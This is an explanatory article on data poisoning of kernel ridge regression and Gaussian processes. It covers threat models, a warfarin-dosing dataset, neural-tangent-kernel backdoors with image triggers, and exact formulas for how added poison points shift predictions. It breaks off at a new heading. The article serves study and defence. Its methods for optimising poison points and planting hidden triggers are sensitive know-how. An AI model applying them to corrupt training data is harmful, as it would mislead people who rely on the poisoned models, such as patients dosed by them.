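# Data poisoning of kernel regression and Gaussian processes

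## Kernel regression, Gaussian processes and poisoned training data

Data poisoning is the manipulation of a model's training data to change its predictions. Kernel regression and Gaussian processes are closely related methods for predicting a number, such as a drug dose or a house price, from past examples. Both combine the known examples' values, with weights that depend on how similar the examples are to the new case. Anyone who can add examples to the training set can therefore change the predictions, and the damage depends on how much weight the added examples receive.

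Opportunities to poison training data often arise in ordinary data collection. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) notes that a public dataset for dosing the blood thinner warfarin came from 59 contributors, who each supplied about 1.7% of it on average. One dishonest contributor could have poisoned about that share of the data.

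### Predictions as weighted labels

A training set holds n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, each with a label yᵢ, the number to predict. A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs. Formally, k must be symmetric, and the sum Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) must be at least zero for any inputs and coefficients (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*). This guarantees that the matrix inverse in the formulas below exists.

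Kernel ridge regression looks for the function f that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖².

The first term is the squared misfit to the labels. The second is a charge for roughness, since the norm ‖f‖ grows as f becomes less smooth, and λ > 0 sets the price. The minimiser has an exact formula:

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y, with σ² = nλ.

Here K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k(x) is the column of kernel values between the new input x and each training input, y is the column of labels and I is the identity matrix. Grouping the same terms differently gives

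f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x)yᵢ, where w(x) = (K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x).

The prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the inputs. Shifting one label yᵢ by δ therefore moves the prediction at x by exactly wᵢ(x)δ, and this effect doesn't level off however large δ is.

An example with two training points, at 0 and 1 on a line, shows how the weights behave. The kernel is Gaussian with length scale 1 (defined below), and σ² = 0.1. At x = 0 the prediction is 0.87y₁ + 0.07y₂, so it depends mostly on the first label. At x = −1 it is 0.69y₁ − 0.26y₂. Weights in kernel ridge regression can be negative, as the second one is here, so an attacker who raises a label in one place may push predictions down somewhere else.

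A Gaussian process reaches the same formula from probability. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, with the kernel as their covariance. Suppose the labels are values of such a random function, with average zero, plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². Conditioning on the observed labels gives another Gaussian process, with mean and covariance

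m(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

c(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x′).

The Gaussian process posterior mean equals the kernel ridge prediction whenever σ² = nλ, an identity that Kanagawa and colleagues trace to work from 1970. An earlier report, *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018), describes the assumed noise and the ridge penalty as essentially equivalent ways of smoothing the fit. Under this identity, any poisoning attack on one prediction is also an attack on the other. A user who holds λ fixed while the dataset grows is implicitly assuming more and more noise, which matters when comparing papers.

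A Gaussian process adds the second formula. Setting x′ = x gives the variance c(x, x), which is the square of the model's error bar. The labels y do not appear in it, so an absurd label does not change the model's stated confidence. In the two-point example, the variance at x = −1 is 0.61 whether the labels are 3 and 4 or 3 and 4,000.

The variance is independent of the labels only while the kernel settings and σ² stay fixed. Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2024) note in *Robust and Conjugate Gaussian Process Regression* that users commonly choose these values by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability density the model assigns to the observed labels. The labels then affect the variance through the chosen values. They also note that the exact formulas require n³ operations and n² storage.

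An older and simpler method also goes by the name "kernel regression". The Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which Zhao and Wan (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, take as their starting point, is

f(x) = Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h)yᵢ / Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h).

K is now a function that weights each training point by its offset from x, and the bandwidth h sets the width of the neighbourhood. The prediction doesn't require a matrix inverse. As long as K is never negative, the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so the prediction is a local average. With the two points and the Gaussian kernel from before, the prediction at x = −1 is 0.82y₁ + 0.18y₂, without the earlier negative weight.

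An average always lies between the smallest and largest labels, but an attacker who chooses the largest label also sets that upper limit. Zhao and Wan observe that a tiny fraction of altered labels can carry the estimate far from the truth if those labels are large enough. They also stress that the poisoned share of the data near one query can be large even when the share of the whole dataset is small, and a local method depends on the share near the query. Results for this estimator do not automatically apply to kernel ridge regression, or vice versa. Kanagawa and colleagues warn against confusing the two notions of kernel, since a smoothing function K need not meet the requirement that they place on k.

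### How fast similarity falls with distance

The choice of kernel largely decides how far one poisoned example can reach. Four kernels recur in the poisoning literature.

The linear kernel, k(x, x′) = xᵀx′, grows as the inputs get longer in a shared direction, so it does not measure closeness. A training point far from the origin can therefore change predictions everywhere along that direction. Kernel ridge regression with this kernel is ordinary linear ridge regression without an intercept.

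The Gaussian kernel, also called the radial basis function or RBF kernel, is exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is the distance between the two inputs and ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which the kernel treats inputs as similar. The Laplace kernel is exp(−r/ℓ). Both equal 1 for identical inputs and die away with distance, at different rates:

| Distance between inputs | Gaussian kernel | Laplace kernel |
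|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| half a length scale | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 1 length scale | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 2 length scales | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 length scales | 0.011 | 0.050 |
| 5 length scales | 0.000004 | 0.007 |

The Gaussian kernel is flat near zero distance, so a poisoned example close to a clean one is nearly interchangeable with it. The Laplace kernel has a sharp peak and drops immediately, but it has a longer tail. Kanagawa and colleagues place both in the Matérn family, with the Laplace kernel near the rough end and the Gaussian as the infinitely smooth limit.

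The neural tangent kernel of a neural network at two inputs x and x′ is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters at those inputs. *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (Hayase and Oh, 2022) explains that this kernel stays constant during training when the network is infinitely wide, and that training on squared loss then amounts to kernel regression with it. The paper plots this kernel and the Laplace kernel, starting from a point on the unit sphere and moving outwards or sideways off the sphere. Close to the starting point, the sideways curves look alike. Further away, the Laplace kernel decays in both directions, while the neural tangent kernel keeps increasing and approaches a straight line. Distance alone therefore does not protect against a poisoned example in regression with the neural tangent kernel.

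Kernel names and scale parameters vary between papers, so comparing attack results requires checking each kernel's formula. In the usual terminology, the "exponential kernel" is the Laplace kernel and the "squared-exponential" is the Gaussian. But Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, an important theoretical paper on kernel poisoning, uses "exponential kernel" for the Gaussian, exp(−r²/2ℓ²). The meaning of γ also varies. Kanagawa and colleagues write the Gaussian kernel as exp(−r²/γ²), where a large γ means a wide kernel, while Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, write it as exp(−γr²/2), where a large γ means a narrow one.

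### The vocabulary of poisoning

A poison point is a training example that the attacker has added or altered. In the warfarin case, it could be a fictitious patient's record or a real patient's record with the dose changed.

An error-raising attack aims to worsen predictions across ordinary inputs. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) call this an availability attack in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, and Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) call it indiscriminate poisoning in their survey, *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. When Müller and colleagues added 2% of poison points to the warfarin data, the mean absolute error of kernel ridge regression rose from 8.41 to 10.98. Cinà and colleagues distinguish indiscriminate poisoning from targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants errors on a few particular clean inputs and doesn't care about the rest.

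A backdoor changes a model's predictions only on inputs that contain a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. Hayase and Oh use photographs of trucks and deer, with faint vertical stripes as the trigger. In the simplest form of the attack, the attacker adds the stripes to some truck pictures, labels those pictures "deer" and puts them in the training set. If the attack works, the trained model classifies plain trucks as trucks and striped trucks as deer, so checking its accuracy on clean pictures does not reveal the backdoor.

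The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that receive the attacker's chosen label. If 720 of 1,000 striped trucks are classified as deer, the rate is 72%. The baseline is slightly above zero because models make mistakes even without poisoning. In Hayase and Oh's experiments, a network trained with no poison had a rate of 5.5%.

Regression predicts numbers, but it can also be used to predict categories such as trucks and deer. With two classes, the regression is fitted to labels of +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the sign of its output gives the predicted class. With ten classes, the regression has ten outputs, and the largest gives the predicted class. Granziol did this with plain linear regression on handwritten digits and got 85% accuracy, compared with about 90% for logistic regression, which is designed for classification. Much of the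 evidence on backdoors in kernel methods comes from regressions used this way.

### Why kernels simplify the attacker's problem

An attacker cannot judge a poison point by inspecting it. What counts is the model that results after the victim has trained on it, and every small change to the point produces a different model. This makes the choice of poison points a bilevel optimisation, one optimisation nested inside another. Write D for the clean training data, P for the poison points and V for a set of clean examples that the attacker keeps aside for scoring. In essence, the formulation that Jagielski and colleagues use for regression is

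maximise over P: W(V, f\*)

subject to: f\* minimises L(D ∪ P, f) over f.

The lower line describes the victim's training, which fits a model f\* to the clean and poisoned data together by minimising the training loss L. The upper line is the attacker's objective. For an error-raising attack, W is the error of f\* on V. For a backdoor, Hayase and Oh minimise instead, scoring the model on both clean inputs with their true labels and triggered inputs with the attacker's label. The clean inputs are included to keep the backdoor hidden.

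To improve P step by step, the attacker needs the gradient of W with respect to the poison points. P affects W only through the victim's training, which makes this gradient hard to compute for neural networks. One approach solves a system of equations describing the trained optimum, but Müller and colleagues note that the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of parameters, which rules out models with millions of them. Another approach differentiates through the training run itself, but Hayase and Oh reject it because it is slow and its gradients are too noisy to use.

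With kernel ridge regression the inner problem has already been solved on paper. Let K̃, k̃(x) and ỹ be the kernel matrix, kernel column and label column for D and P together. The victim's trained model is k̃(x)ᵀ(K̃ + σ²I)⁻¹ỹ, and the error-raising attack becomes a single maximisation:

maximise over P: Σ (k̃(v)ᵀ(K̃ + σ²I)⁻¹ỹ − u)², summed over the examples (v, u) in V.

Poison inputs appear in K̃ and k̃, and poison labels in ỹ. Wherever the kernel is smooth, the attacker can differentiate the whole expression without simulating a training run. Hayase and Oh use the same substitution, without the ridge term, to build backdoors.

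The problem is easier but still difficult. The objective has many local optima, and Hayase and Oh found that their search always ended near where it began, so the starting points matter a lot. The computation for each evaluation grows with the cube of the number of training examples, which they name as their main limitation. The closed form also assumes squared loss and fixed kernel settings. If the victim refits the length scale after the data is poisoned, the attacker again faces an inner optimisation that the formula omits. Against a neural network, the kernel is only a surrogate, a model the attacker computes with in place of the real one.

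### From support vector machines to kernel theory

According to Biggio and colleagues, researchers before 2012 had studied poisoning only for simple anomaly detectors. Their attack targeted support vector machines, classifiers that also use kernels, by moving a mislabelled point step by step in the direction that raised validation error. Jagielski and colleagues made the first systematic study of poisoning linear regression in 2018, and Müller and colleagues ran the first tests on nonlinear regressors, including kernel ridge regression, in 2020. Hayase and Oh published their neural tangent backdoor attack in 2022. Proofs came last, in 2025 and 2026. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one sufficiently long poison point, placed in a random direction, can with high probability give a linear regressor a backdoor. *When Stronger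 Triggers Backfire* (2026) proves that, for regularised linear models with many input dimensions, the quantity governing attack success peaks at a finite trigger strength, so strengthening the trigger further can weaken the attack. For nonlinear kernels, Granziol's 2026 paper gives a formula for the effect of a tight cluster of identically labelled poison points and identifies conditions under which the cluster stays effective while leaving almost no trace in the curvature of the model's loss.

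## Fixing what the attacker knows and controls

Some of the researchers in that history assumed the attacker had access to the whole training set and the learner's exact settings, while others assumed almost no access. A result for one attacker may not hold for another, so an assessor first has to specify the attacker's goal, what they know, what they can change, and how much of it they can change. Security researchers call this description a threat model.

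### What the attacker wants

An attacker can aim for general error, targeted errors or a backdoor, and in regression may also care about the direction of the error. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, distinguish attackers who accept any error from those who want a specific kind, such as overestimates. In warfarin dosing, for example, too much of the drug can cause bleeding and too little can lead to clotting, but mean squared error, the usual score in these experiments, treats a dose 10 mg too high the same as one 10 mg too low.

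Most published attacks on regression aim to raise the model's overall error. Targeting a single prediction takes little new mathematics, because the attacker can score the poisoned model on the chosen input instead of on a broad validation set. Jagielski and colleagues point this out but leave the experiments to future work, so their results don't show how easily someone could corrupt the dose predicted for one particular patient.

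### What the attacker knows

Papers usually describe the attacker's knowledge as "white-box" or "black-box", but they define these terms differently. Jagielski and colleagues' white-box attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. For a kernel learner, that would include the kernel, the length scale and the ridge term. Zhao and Wan's attacker also knows the true function behind the labels and the noise in each label, neither of which the victim knows.

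"Black-box" is looser still:

- Jagielski and colleagues withhold the training set but let the attacker collect a similar one, called substitute data. The attacker still knows the features and the learning algorithm.
- Müller and colleagues also provide substitute data, but their attacker doesn't know what kind of regressor the victim uses.
- Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, hide the victim's model and give the attacker the entire training set. Their attacker is the owner of the data, who alters it slightly before publication so that anyone who trains on it without permission gets a poor model.

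Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use "limited knowledge" for an attacker who knows the training data, the features, the model and its loss function, and lacks only knowledge of the defence. Jagielski and colleagues would call most of that white-box. Listing what the attacker has is safer than relying on the label.

The list should also cover what the victim does with the data after receiving it. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, found that Yuan and Wu's attack is vulnerable to image transformations and to adversarial training, which means training on deliberately perturbed inputs. An owner who uses the attack to protect data is assuming that the victim does neither.

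### What the attacker can change

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues separate attackers who can change only labels, only features, or both. Attackers also differ in whether they add points or alter existing ones. In kernel ridge regression with fixed settings, altering labels doesn't change the weights, so the prediction at x shifts by the sum of wᵢ(x)δᵢ over the altered labels. If labels must stay between 0 and 1, an attacker who alters q of them can move the prediction by at most the sum of the q largest values of |wᵢ(x)|. Adding a point or moving an input changes the kernel matrix, and therefore the weights on the clean points.

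The budget covers the number of points, the range their values may take and the size of each change. Percentages need care because papers calculate them differently. Jagielski and colleagues divide the number of poison points by the size of the final dataset. *Closing the BIG-LID* (Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues, 2021), which extended the gradient attack to nonlinear regression, does the same. Müller and colleagues divide by the number of clean points. Adding twenty poison points to a hundred clean ones is 20% poisoning by Müller and colleagues' method and 16.7% by the other, though the difference is negligible at 2%.

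| Study and learner | Goal | Knowledge | Control | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, white-box gradient attack on linear regression | General error | Training data, learner, trained parameters | Adds points, choosing features and labels | Capped number of points, all values from 0 to 1 |
| Weerasinghe and colleagues, white-box gradient attack on nonlinear ridge regression | General error | Training data, learner and its settings | Adds shifted copies of real points | Up to 10% of the final data, each value within 0.1 of the original |
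| Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, stealthy gradient attack on linear regression and neural networks | General error without detection | Training data, model and loss, but not the defence | Adds points, choosing features and labels | Sometimes a large share, with a penalty for conspicuous points |
| Müller and colleagues, black-box Flip attack on seven regressors, including kernel ridge | General error | Substitute data and the valid label range | Adds real feature records with false labels | Up to 10% of the clean data, labels within the valid range |
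| Hayase and Oh, neural tangent backdoor in neural networks | Backdoor | Training data and network design | Adds altered images with the target label | 1 to 30 images, against about 8,000 clean ones |
| Zhao and Wan, label corruption in local averaging | General error, and error at the worst input | Everything, including the true function and the noise | Alters existing labels | Up to q labels, any value |
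| Yuan and Wu, small changes to every training point of a neural network | General error | Whole training set, but not the model | Alters features and leaves labels alone | Every point, with each pixel value moving by at most 0.03 to 0.3 |

These attackers can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. Zhao and Wan's attacker knows everything but can change only labels. Yuan and Wu's can change every point, but only slightly, and the attack depends on changing them all. When Yuan and Wu poisoned only part of the data, test accuracy did not fall much, because the networks could learn from the clean remainder. The attack therefore suits a dataset's owner, who can alter all of it, better than someone who contributes a few records.

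### The warfarin dataset

For the warfarin data, Müller and colleagues chose their 2% budget to match the average share contributed by each of the 59 contributors, about 1.7%. They argue that a single person, such as a malicious doctor, could carry out an attack of this size.

The 1.7% figure depends on who counts as a contributor. *Ensemble of Machine Learning Algorithms Using the Stacked Generalization Approach* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes the same resource as 6,256 patients from 22 research groups. An average individual contributor would account for about 106 of those patients, and an average group for about 284, or 4.5%. If one person prepares a whole group's records for submission, the budget should be 4.5%. Both averages understate the share of the largest contributors, who matter most here.

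The attacker's control is easier to specify. Contributors can falsify their own patients' doses or invent patients, but they can't change anyone else's records. The false doses must also be plausible, because routine data cleaning would catch a crude attack. Ma and colleagues, for example, removed one patient as an outlier because the recorded dose was 315 mg a week. This is a good reason to keep false labels within a valid range, as Müller and colleagues do.

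Their "black-box" attacker knows more than the term suggests. In their tests on 26 datasets, including the warfarin dataset, the attacker's substitute data were a random quarter of the dataset. For warfarin, that is as much data as fifteen average contributors would hold, and it comes from the same population as the victim's data. A lone doctor would have less data, probably from one hospital.

On the other hand, Ma and colleagues downloaded the dataset from a public website. An attacker could do the same and compute poison points against the real training data. Contributors to the original collection could not have read the finished dataset beforehand, but an attacker could read it before contributing to a later version or to a hospital that combines the public data with its own.

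### Worst-case or realistic attackers

Weerasinghe and colleagues assume the attacker knows the clean data, the learning algorithm and its settings, and concede that this may make the attacker too powerful. They make the assumption anyway because relying on secrecy is poor security practice, and because a defence that survives a strong attacker should also survive a weaker one.

The point about secrecy seems especially strong for kernel methods, because they have few settings to keep secret. A Gaussian kernel has one length scale, and the regression has one ridge term. An attacker who has the data can often recover both by running the same standard fitting procedure as the victim.

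The case against worst-case assumptions rests on how organisations handle data. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Outsiders had no access to training data according to 71.6% of respondents, while 6.6% said their data was public. A backdoor attacker also needs to submit inputs that carry the trigger, and only 4.7% of respondents allowed outsiders access to both the training data and the deployed model's inputs. The share of training data altered in research also looked high. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, mostly on images, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data and the other three altered more. Respondents rarely drew 10% to 30% of their data from public sources, and tended to use either a lot of public data or none.

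Training data that outsiders cannot access can still contain poison. More than two-fifths of respondents with inaccessible training data took some of it from public sources, where an outsider could plant points before anyone collects them. Grosse and colleagues did not find out what checks companies run on such data. Their respondents came largely from personal contacts, social media and online AI communities, so the percentages are a rough guide.

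Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also criticise unrealistic threat models. They give their attacker the full training data but object to the goal most studies assume, which is to maximise damage regardless of the risk of detection. A victim who notices the poison can discard the dataset, so their attacker accepts less damage per point in exchange for concealment. It got past existing defences without knowing which one the victim used.

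That result weakens the argument that a defence against strong attackers will also stop weak ones. A filter can catch the most damaging points and miss subtler ones, so "strongest" only has meaning relative to a specific attack goal.

The same authors justify assuming a large attack budget in some settings. Sensors from a single supplier share vulnerabilities, so an attacker who can compromise one can compromise many with little extra effort. But in a medical dataset with 59 contributors, an attacker would probably have to corrupt them one at a time.

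The right attacker to assume depends on whether the aim is to show that a system is in danger or that it is safe. An attack is the most persuasive evidence of danger when the attacker knew little, because real attackers could then do the same. To show safety most persuasively, researchers should test the system against attackers who know a great deal, including the defence, and also against attackers who try to stay hidden.

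### Three meanings of "2% poison"

Ma and colleagues had 5,743 patients after exclusions, and 2% of that is about 115 records. If the attacker can choose both features and labels freely, these records could describe invented patients with combinations of age, weight and genes that no clinic has seen. Under the rules of the Flip attack, they would describe believable patients with doses at the edge of the valid range. If every value had to stay within a small box around a real record, they would be near-copies of real patients with slightly wrong doses.

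These limits affect how far an attacker can move a prediction, even when the poisoned share of the data stays the same. In the earlier two-point example, the label at x = 0 had a weight of 0.87 in the prediction at that point. Suppose the attacker changes only this label, its correct value is 0.3, and valid labels run from 0 to 1. If the attacker can write any number, they can move the prediction as far as they like. If the label has to stay within the valid range, they can move the prediction by at most 0.61, by raising the label to 1. If it has to stay within 0.1 of the correct value, they can move the prediction by at most 0.087.

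Published results vary just as widely, though the datasets and learners differ too much to compare cleanly. When Weerasinghe and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data within a box of 0.1, the mean squared error of an undefended nonlinear ridge model rose by 7.4%, 24.4% and 28.8% on three datasets. Müller and colleagues doubled the error of most regressors by poisoning only 4% of the data, with false labels allowed anywhere in the valid range. Jagielski and colleagues, who let the attacker choose features as well as labels, report that the error of linear regression increased by a factor of 155.7.

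Small limits on each feature can also allow a large change to the whole input. Weerasinghe and colleagues, like Yuan and Wu, limit each value separately, but a Gaussian kernel depends on the total distance between two inputs. If each of d features moves by ε, the input moves by ε√d. Yuan and Wu allow each pixel value in one set of small colour photographs to change by 8/255, about 3% of its range. Each photograph has 3,072 values, so it can move by up to 1.74. At that distance, a Gaussian kernel with length scale 1 would give the original and altered photographs a similarity of only 0.22, even though a person might barely see the difference.

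## Calculating how an added point changes a prediction

Adding a point is harder to analyse than altering a label, because it also changes the weights on the clean points. But a short calculation using only quantities from the clean model gives the exact effect of one added point on every prediction.

### One extra row and column

Kernel ridge regression stores one coefficient per training point. Its prediction at x is the sum of those coefficients, each multiplied by the kernel value between x and the training point. The clean coefficients are A⁻¹y, where A is the clean matrix K + σ²I. We want to find how far the prediction at a test input xₐ moves when the attacker adds an input xₚ with label yₚ.

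The extra point adds one row and one column to the matrix. The new coefficients, α for the clean points and β for the poison point, solve

Aα + k(xₚ)β = y

k(xₚ)ᵀα + (k(xₚ, xₚ) + σ²)β = yₚ.

The first equation gives α = A⁻¹y − A⁻¹k(xₚ)β, which is the old coefficients minus a correction proportional to β. Putting this into the second equation gives

k(xₚ)ᵀA⁻¹y + [k(xₚ, xₚ) − k(xₚ)ᵀA⁻¹k(xₚ) + σ²]β = yₚ.

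The first term is f(xₚ), the clean model's prediction at the poison input. The bracket is c(xₚ, xₚ) + σ², where c is the posterior covariance, the similarity that remains between two inputs after accounting for the clean data. So

β = (yₚ − f(xₚ)) / (c(xₚ, xₚ) + σ²).

The new prediction at xₐ is k(xₐ)ᵀα + k(xₐ, xₚ)β. Substituting for α turns this into f(xₐ) + c(xₚ, xₐ)β, and the change is therefore

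Δf(xₐ) = c(xₚ, xₐ) / (c(xₚ, xₚ) + σ²) × (yₚ − f(xₚ)).

Non-adversarial work on Gaussian processes has long used the same update. *Efficient computation of the Knowledge Gradient for Bayesian Optimization* (2022) uses it to estimate how much a planned measurement would change the model, and *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (2017) derives it the same way, by adding a row and column. An attacker can use it to compare candidate poison points efficiently, because A needs to be inverted only once and each candidate then takes about n² operations.

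The formula is exact for any label, including one that noise could not plausibly produce. It assumes that the kernel settings and σ² stay fixed when the point is added, though fixing λ instead of σ² makes little difference for one point among thousands.

### Reach, resistance and surprise

The numerator c(xₚ, xₐ) measures how similar the poison point is to the test input after accounting for the clean data. Like the label weights, it can be negative.

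The denominator c(xₚ, xₚ) + σ² is the resistance, the sum of the clean model's variance at the poison input and the assumed noise variance of the label. Lower resistance doesn't always mean a larger change in the prediction, because clean points near xₚ lower the resistance but usually reduce the reach by a larger proportion. At the poison input itself, the reach divided by the resistance is c(xₚ, xₚ) / (c(xₚ, xₚ) + σ²), which falls towards zero as clean data accumulate nearby.

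The last factor, yₚ − f(xₚ), is the surprise, or the gap between the poison label and the clean model's prediction. If the label matches the prediction, adding the point changes no predictions. Doubling the gap doubles the change in every prediction. Because the gap is measured from the model's prediction and not from the truth, a genuine but unusual patient record changes the model exactly as much as a malicious record with the same values.

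The textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes* writes the same change as a product of three factors: the model's error bar at xₐ, the correlation between the new label and the function value at xₐ, and the surprise measured in standard deviations. Since a correlation cannot exceed one, a poison label must be extreme to move a prediction with a small error bar by much.

### A worked example

This example uses a Gaussian kernel with length scale 1 and σ² = 0.1. The training set has one clean point, at 0, with label −1. The attacker adds a poison point at 1 with label +1.

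The clean model predicts −0.551 at the poison input, so the surprise is 1.551. The clean variance there is 0.666, which makes the resistance 0.766. For a test input at 1.2 the reach is 0.712, and the change is 0.712 / 0.766 × 1.551 = 1.44. The same calculation at other inputs gives:

| Test input | Clean prediction | Change | Poisoned prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.55 | −0.40 | −0.95 |
| 0 | −0.91 | +0.11 | −0.80 |
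| 1 | −0.55 | +1.35 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | −0.44 | +1.44 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.12 | +1.08 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.00 | +0.02 | 0.02 |

The clean point limits how much nearby predictions change, so the prediction at 0 barely moves. The largest change, about 1.46, is near 1.3 rather than at the poison point, because the clean point has less influence there. At −1 the reach is negative, so the prediction falls even though the attacker added a high label. At 4, three length scales from the poison point, the prediction hardly changes.

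The poisoned model misses both the poison label and the clean label by 0.20, so training error does not show which point is false. In general, the error left at a poison point after training is σ² / (c(xₚ, xₚ) + σ²) times the surprise. In a region with few clean points, this fraction is small, so the model fits the false label closely.

### The formula without noise

Hayase and Oh derive the version with σ² = 0. They describe each input by a feature vector φ(x), chosen so that the inner product of two feature vectors equals the kernel. A matrix P projects any feature vector onto the space spanned by the clean ones, and I − P keeps the remainder, the part that no combination of clean points can reproduce. Their formula is

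Δf(xₐ) = φ(xₚ)(I − P)φ(xₐ)ᵀ / φ(xₚ)(I − P)φ(xₚ)ᵀ × (yₚ − f(xₚ)).

The numerator is c(xₚ, xₐ) and the denominator is c(xₚ, xₚ), both computed without noise. Kanagawa and colleagues describe the same geometry, in which the noise-free variance at an input is the squared distance from its feature vector to the span of the training features.

Removing the noise greatly increases the effect of a poison point that is close to a clean point. Hayase and Oh consider a poison input that differs from a clean one by a small perturbation. As the perturbation shrinks, the reach falls in proportion to its size, but the denominator falls with the square of that size, so the ratio grows. They use this to explain why faint changes to training images can make strong poison.

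In the worked example, the poison point's effect depends heavily on σ². Suppose the clean point stays at 0 and the poison point moves to 0.1. Without noise, the prediction must rise from −1 to +1 within a tenth of a length scale, and it overshoots, so the prediction at 1 goes from −0.61 to 12.1. With σ² = 0.1, the same poison point raises the prediction at 1 by only 1.1, to 0.58. Noise-free calculations can therefore badly overstate a poison point's effect on a regularised model. They are better suited to models that fit their training labels almost exactly, such as the network Hayase and Oh trained until its loss fell below 10⁻⁷.

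### Several points and repeated points

Attackers usually add more than one point, and the effects do not simply add up. Chevalier and Ginsbourger (2012), in *Corrected Kriging update formulae for batch-sequential data assimilation*, give the update for several new measurements at once. (Kriging is the name for Gaussian process regression in geostatistics.) With label noise included, it reads

Δf(xₐ) = c(xₐ)ᵀ(C + σ²I)⁻¹r,

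where r lists the surprises, C holds the posterior covariances between the poison points and c(xₐ) holds those between each poison point and the test input. This has the same form as the original prediction formula. As Chevalier and Ginsbourger point out, the update is an ordinary prediction with the posterior covariance as the kernel. The joint effect of the poison is what a second model would predict if it trained only on the poison points, with c as its kernel and the surprises as its labels.

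For m copies of the same input, every entry of C is the same and the formula collapses to

Δf(xₐ) = c(xₚ, xₐ) / (c(xₚ, xₚ) + σ²/m) × (ȳₚ − f(xₚ)),

where ȳₚ is the average of the copies' labels. The copies act like one point with noise σ²/m. *Generative Modeling of Approximately Periodic Time Series by a Posterior-Weighted Gaussian Process* (2026) proves the equivalence for honest repeated measurements, using a standard identity for inverting structured matrices, and *Practical heteroskedastic Gaussian process modeling for large simulation experiments* (2016) uses it to speed up computation. According to *Adaptive Replication Strategies in Trust-Region-Based Bayesian Optimization of Stochastic Functions* (2025), the cost then depends on the number of distinct inputs instead of the number of measurements. An attacker gets the same saving and can evaluate a thousand copies as easily as one.

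Repeating a poison point reduces only the noise part of the resistance, so each copy adds less than the one before. In the worked example, one poison point at 1 moves the prediction at 1.2 by 1.44. Five copies move it by 1.61, twenty by 1.65, and no number of copies can move it by more than 1.66. The first copy achieves 87% of the maximum shift because σ² is small compared with the clean variance at the poison point. Copies help the attacker more when the ridge term is large.

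### Granziol's approximation for a cluster

Granziol's formula for a tight cluster of poison points is simpler. For m points around an input ζ, all with label y, the change at a triggered test input x₀ is approximately

Δf(x₀) ≈ k₀·y·m / (nλ + k_ζ·m),

where k₀ = k(x₀, ζ) and k_ζ = k(ζ, ζ). While m is much smaller than nλ/k_ζ, the effect grows in proportion to m. It then levels off towards k₀·y/k_ζ and is halfway there at m = nλ/k_ζ. With k₀ = 0.98, k_ζ = 1, nλ = 1 and a label of +1, the change is 0.49 for one copy, 0.82 for five and 0.93 for twenty.

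This is the repeated-point formula with the clean data left out. Granziol replaces both posterior covariances with plain kernel values and treats the clean prediction at the poison input as zero. He explicitly assumes that interactions between the poison and the clean points are negligible at the triggered input. This assumption holds when the poison is several length scales from every clean point and fails when clean points are close.

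Two cases show how it fails. Both use a Gaussian kernel with length scale 1, σ² = nλ = 1, a poison cluster at 1 with label +1, and a test input at 1.2, so k₀ is again 0.98. The first case has one clean point at 0 with label −1. The second has fifty clean points with label −1 at the same input as the poison.

| Poison copies | Granziol's approximation | Exact change, one clean point at 0 | Exact change, fifty clean points at 1 |
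|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 1.25 | 0.55 |

With one clean point, the approximation is too low, mainly because it understates the surprise by treating the clean model's prediction at the poison input as zero instead of −0.30. With fifty clean points, it is far too high for small attacks. Twenty copies of the poison point still leave the prediction at −0.41, and the attacker needs more than fifty copies to change its sign.

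Real backdoor data may well break the assumption. Granziol measured how a trigger moves images' features in a network trained on data with 1% poison. The trigger moved the average features of one class from 5.9 to 1.6 units away from the centre of the target class. The target class has a spread of 2.2 units, so the triggered images end up among clean ones. Granziol uses the measurements to show that poison and triggered test images have similar features in the network, which supports one part of the model. But the measurements also suggest that clean points are too close to ignore.

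The approximation also shows why it matters whether a user fixes λ or σ². Dividing the top and bottom by n, which in Granziol's notation includes the poison points, gives k₀·y·θ / (λ + k_ζ·θ), where θ = m/n is the poisoned share of the data. If λ is fixed, the effect depends on θ, so ten poison points do less in a larger dataset even if all the extra clean points are far away. If σ² is fixed instead, the effect depends on the number of copies, m, and distant clean data do not reduce it.

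### Where predictions are easiest to move

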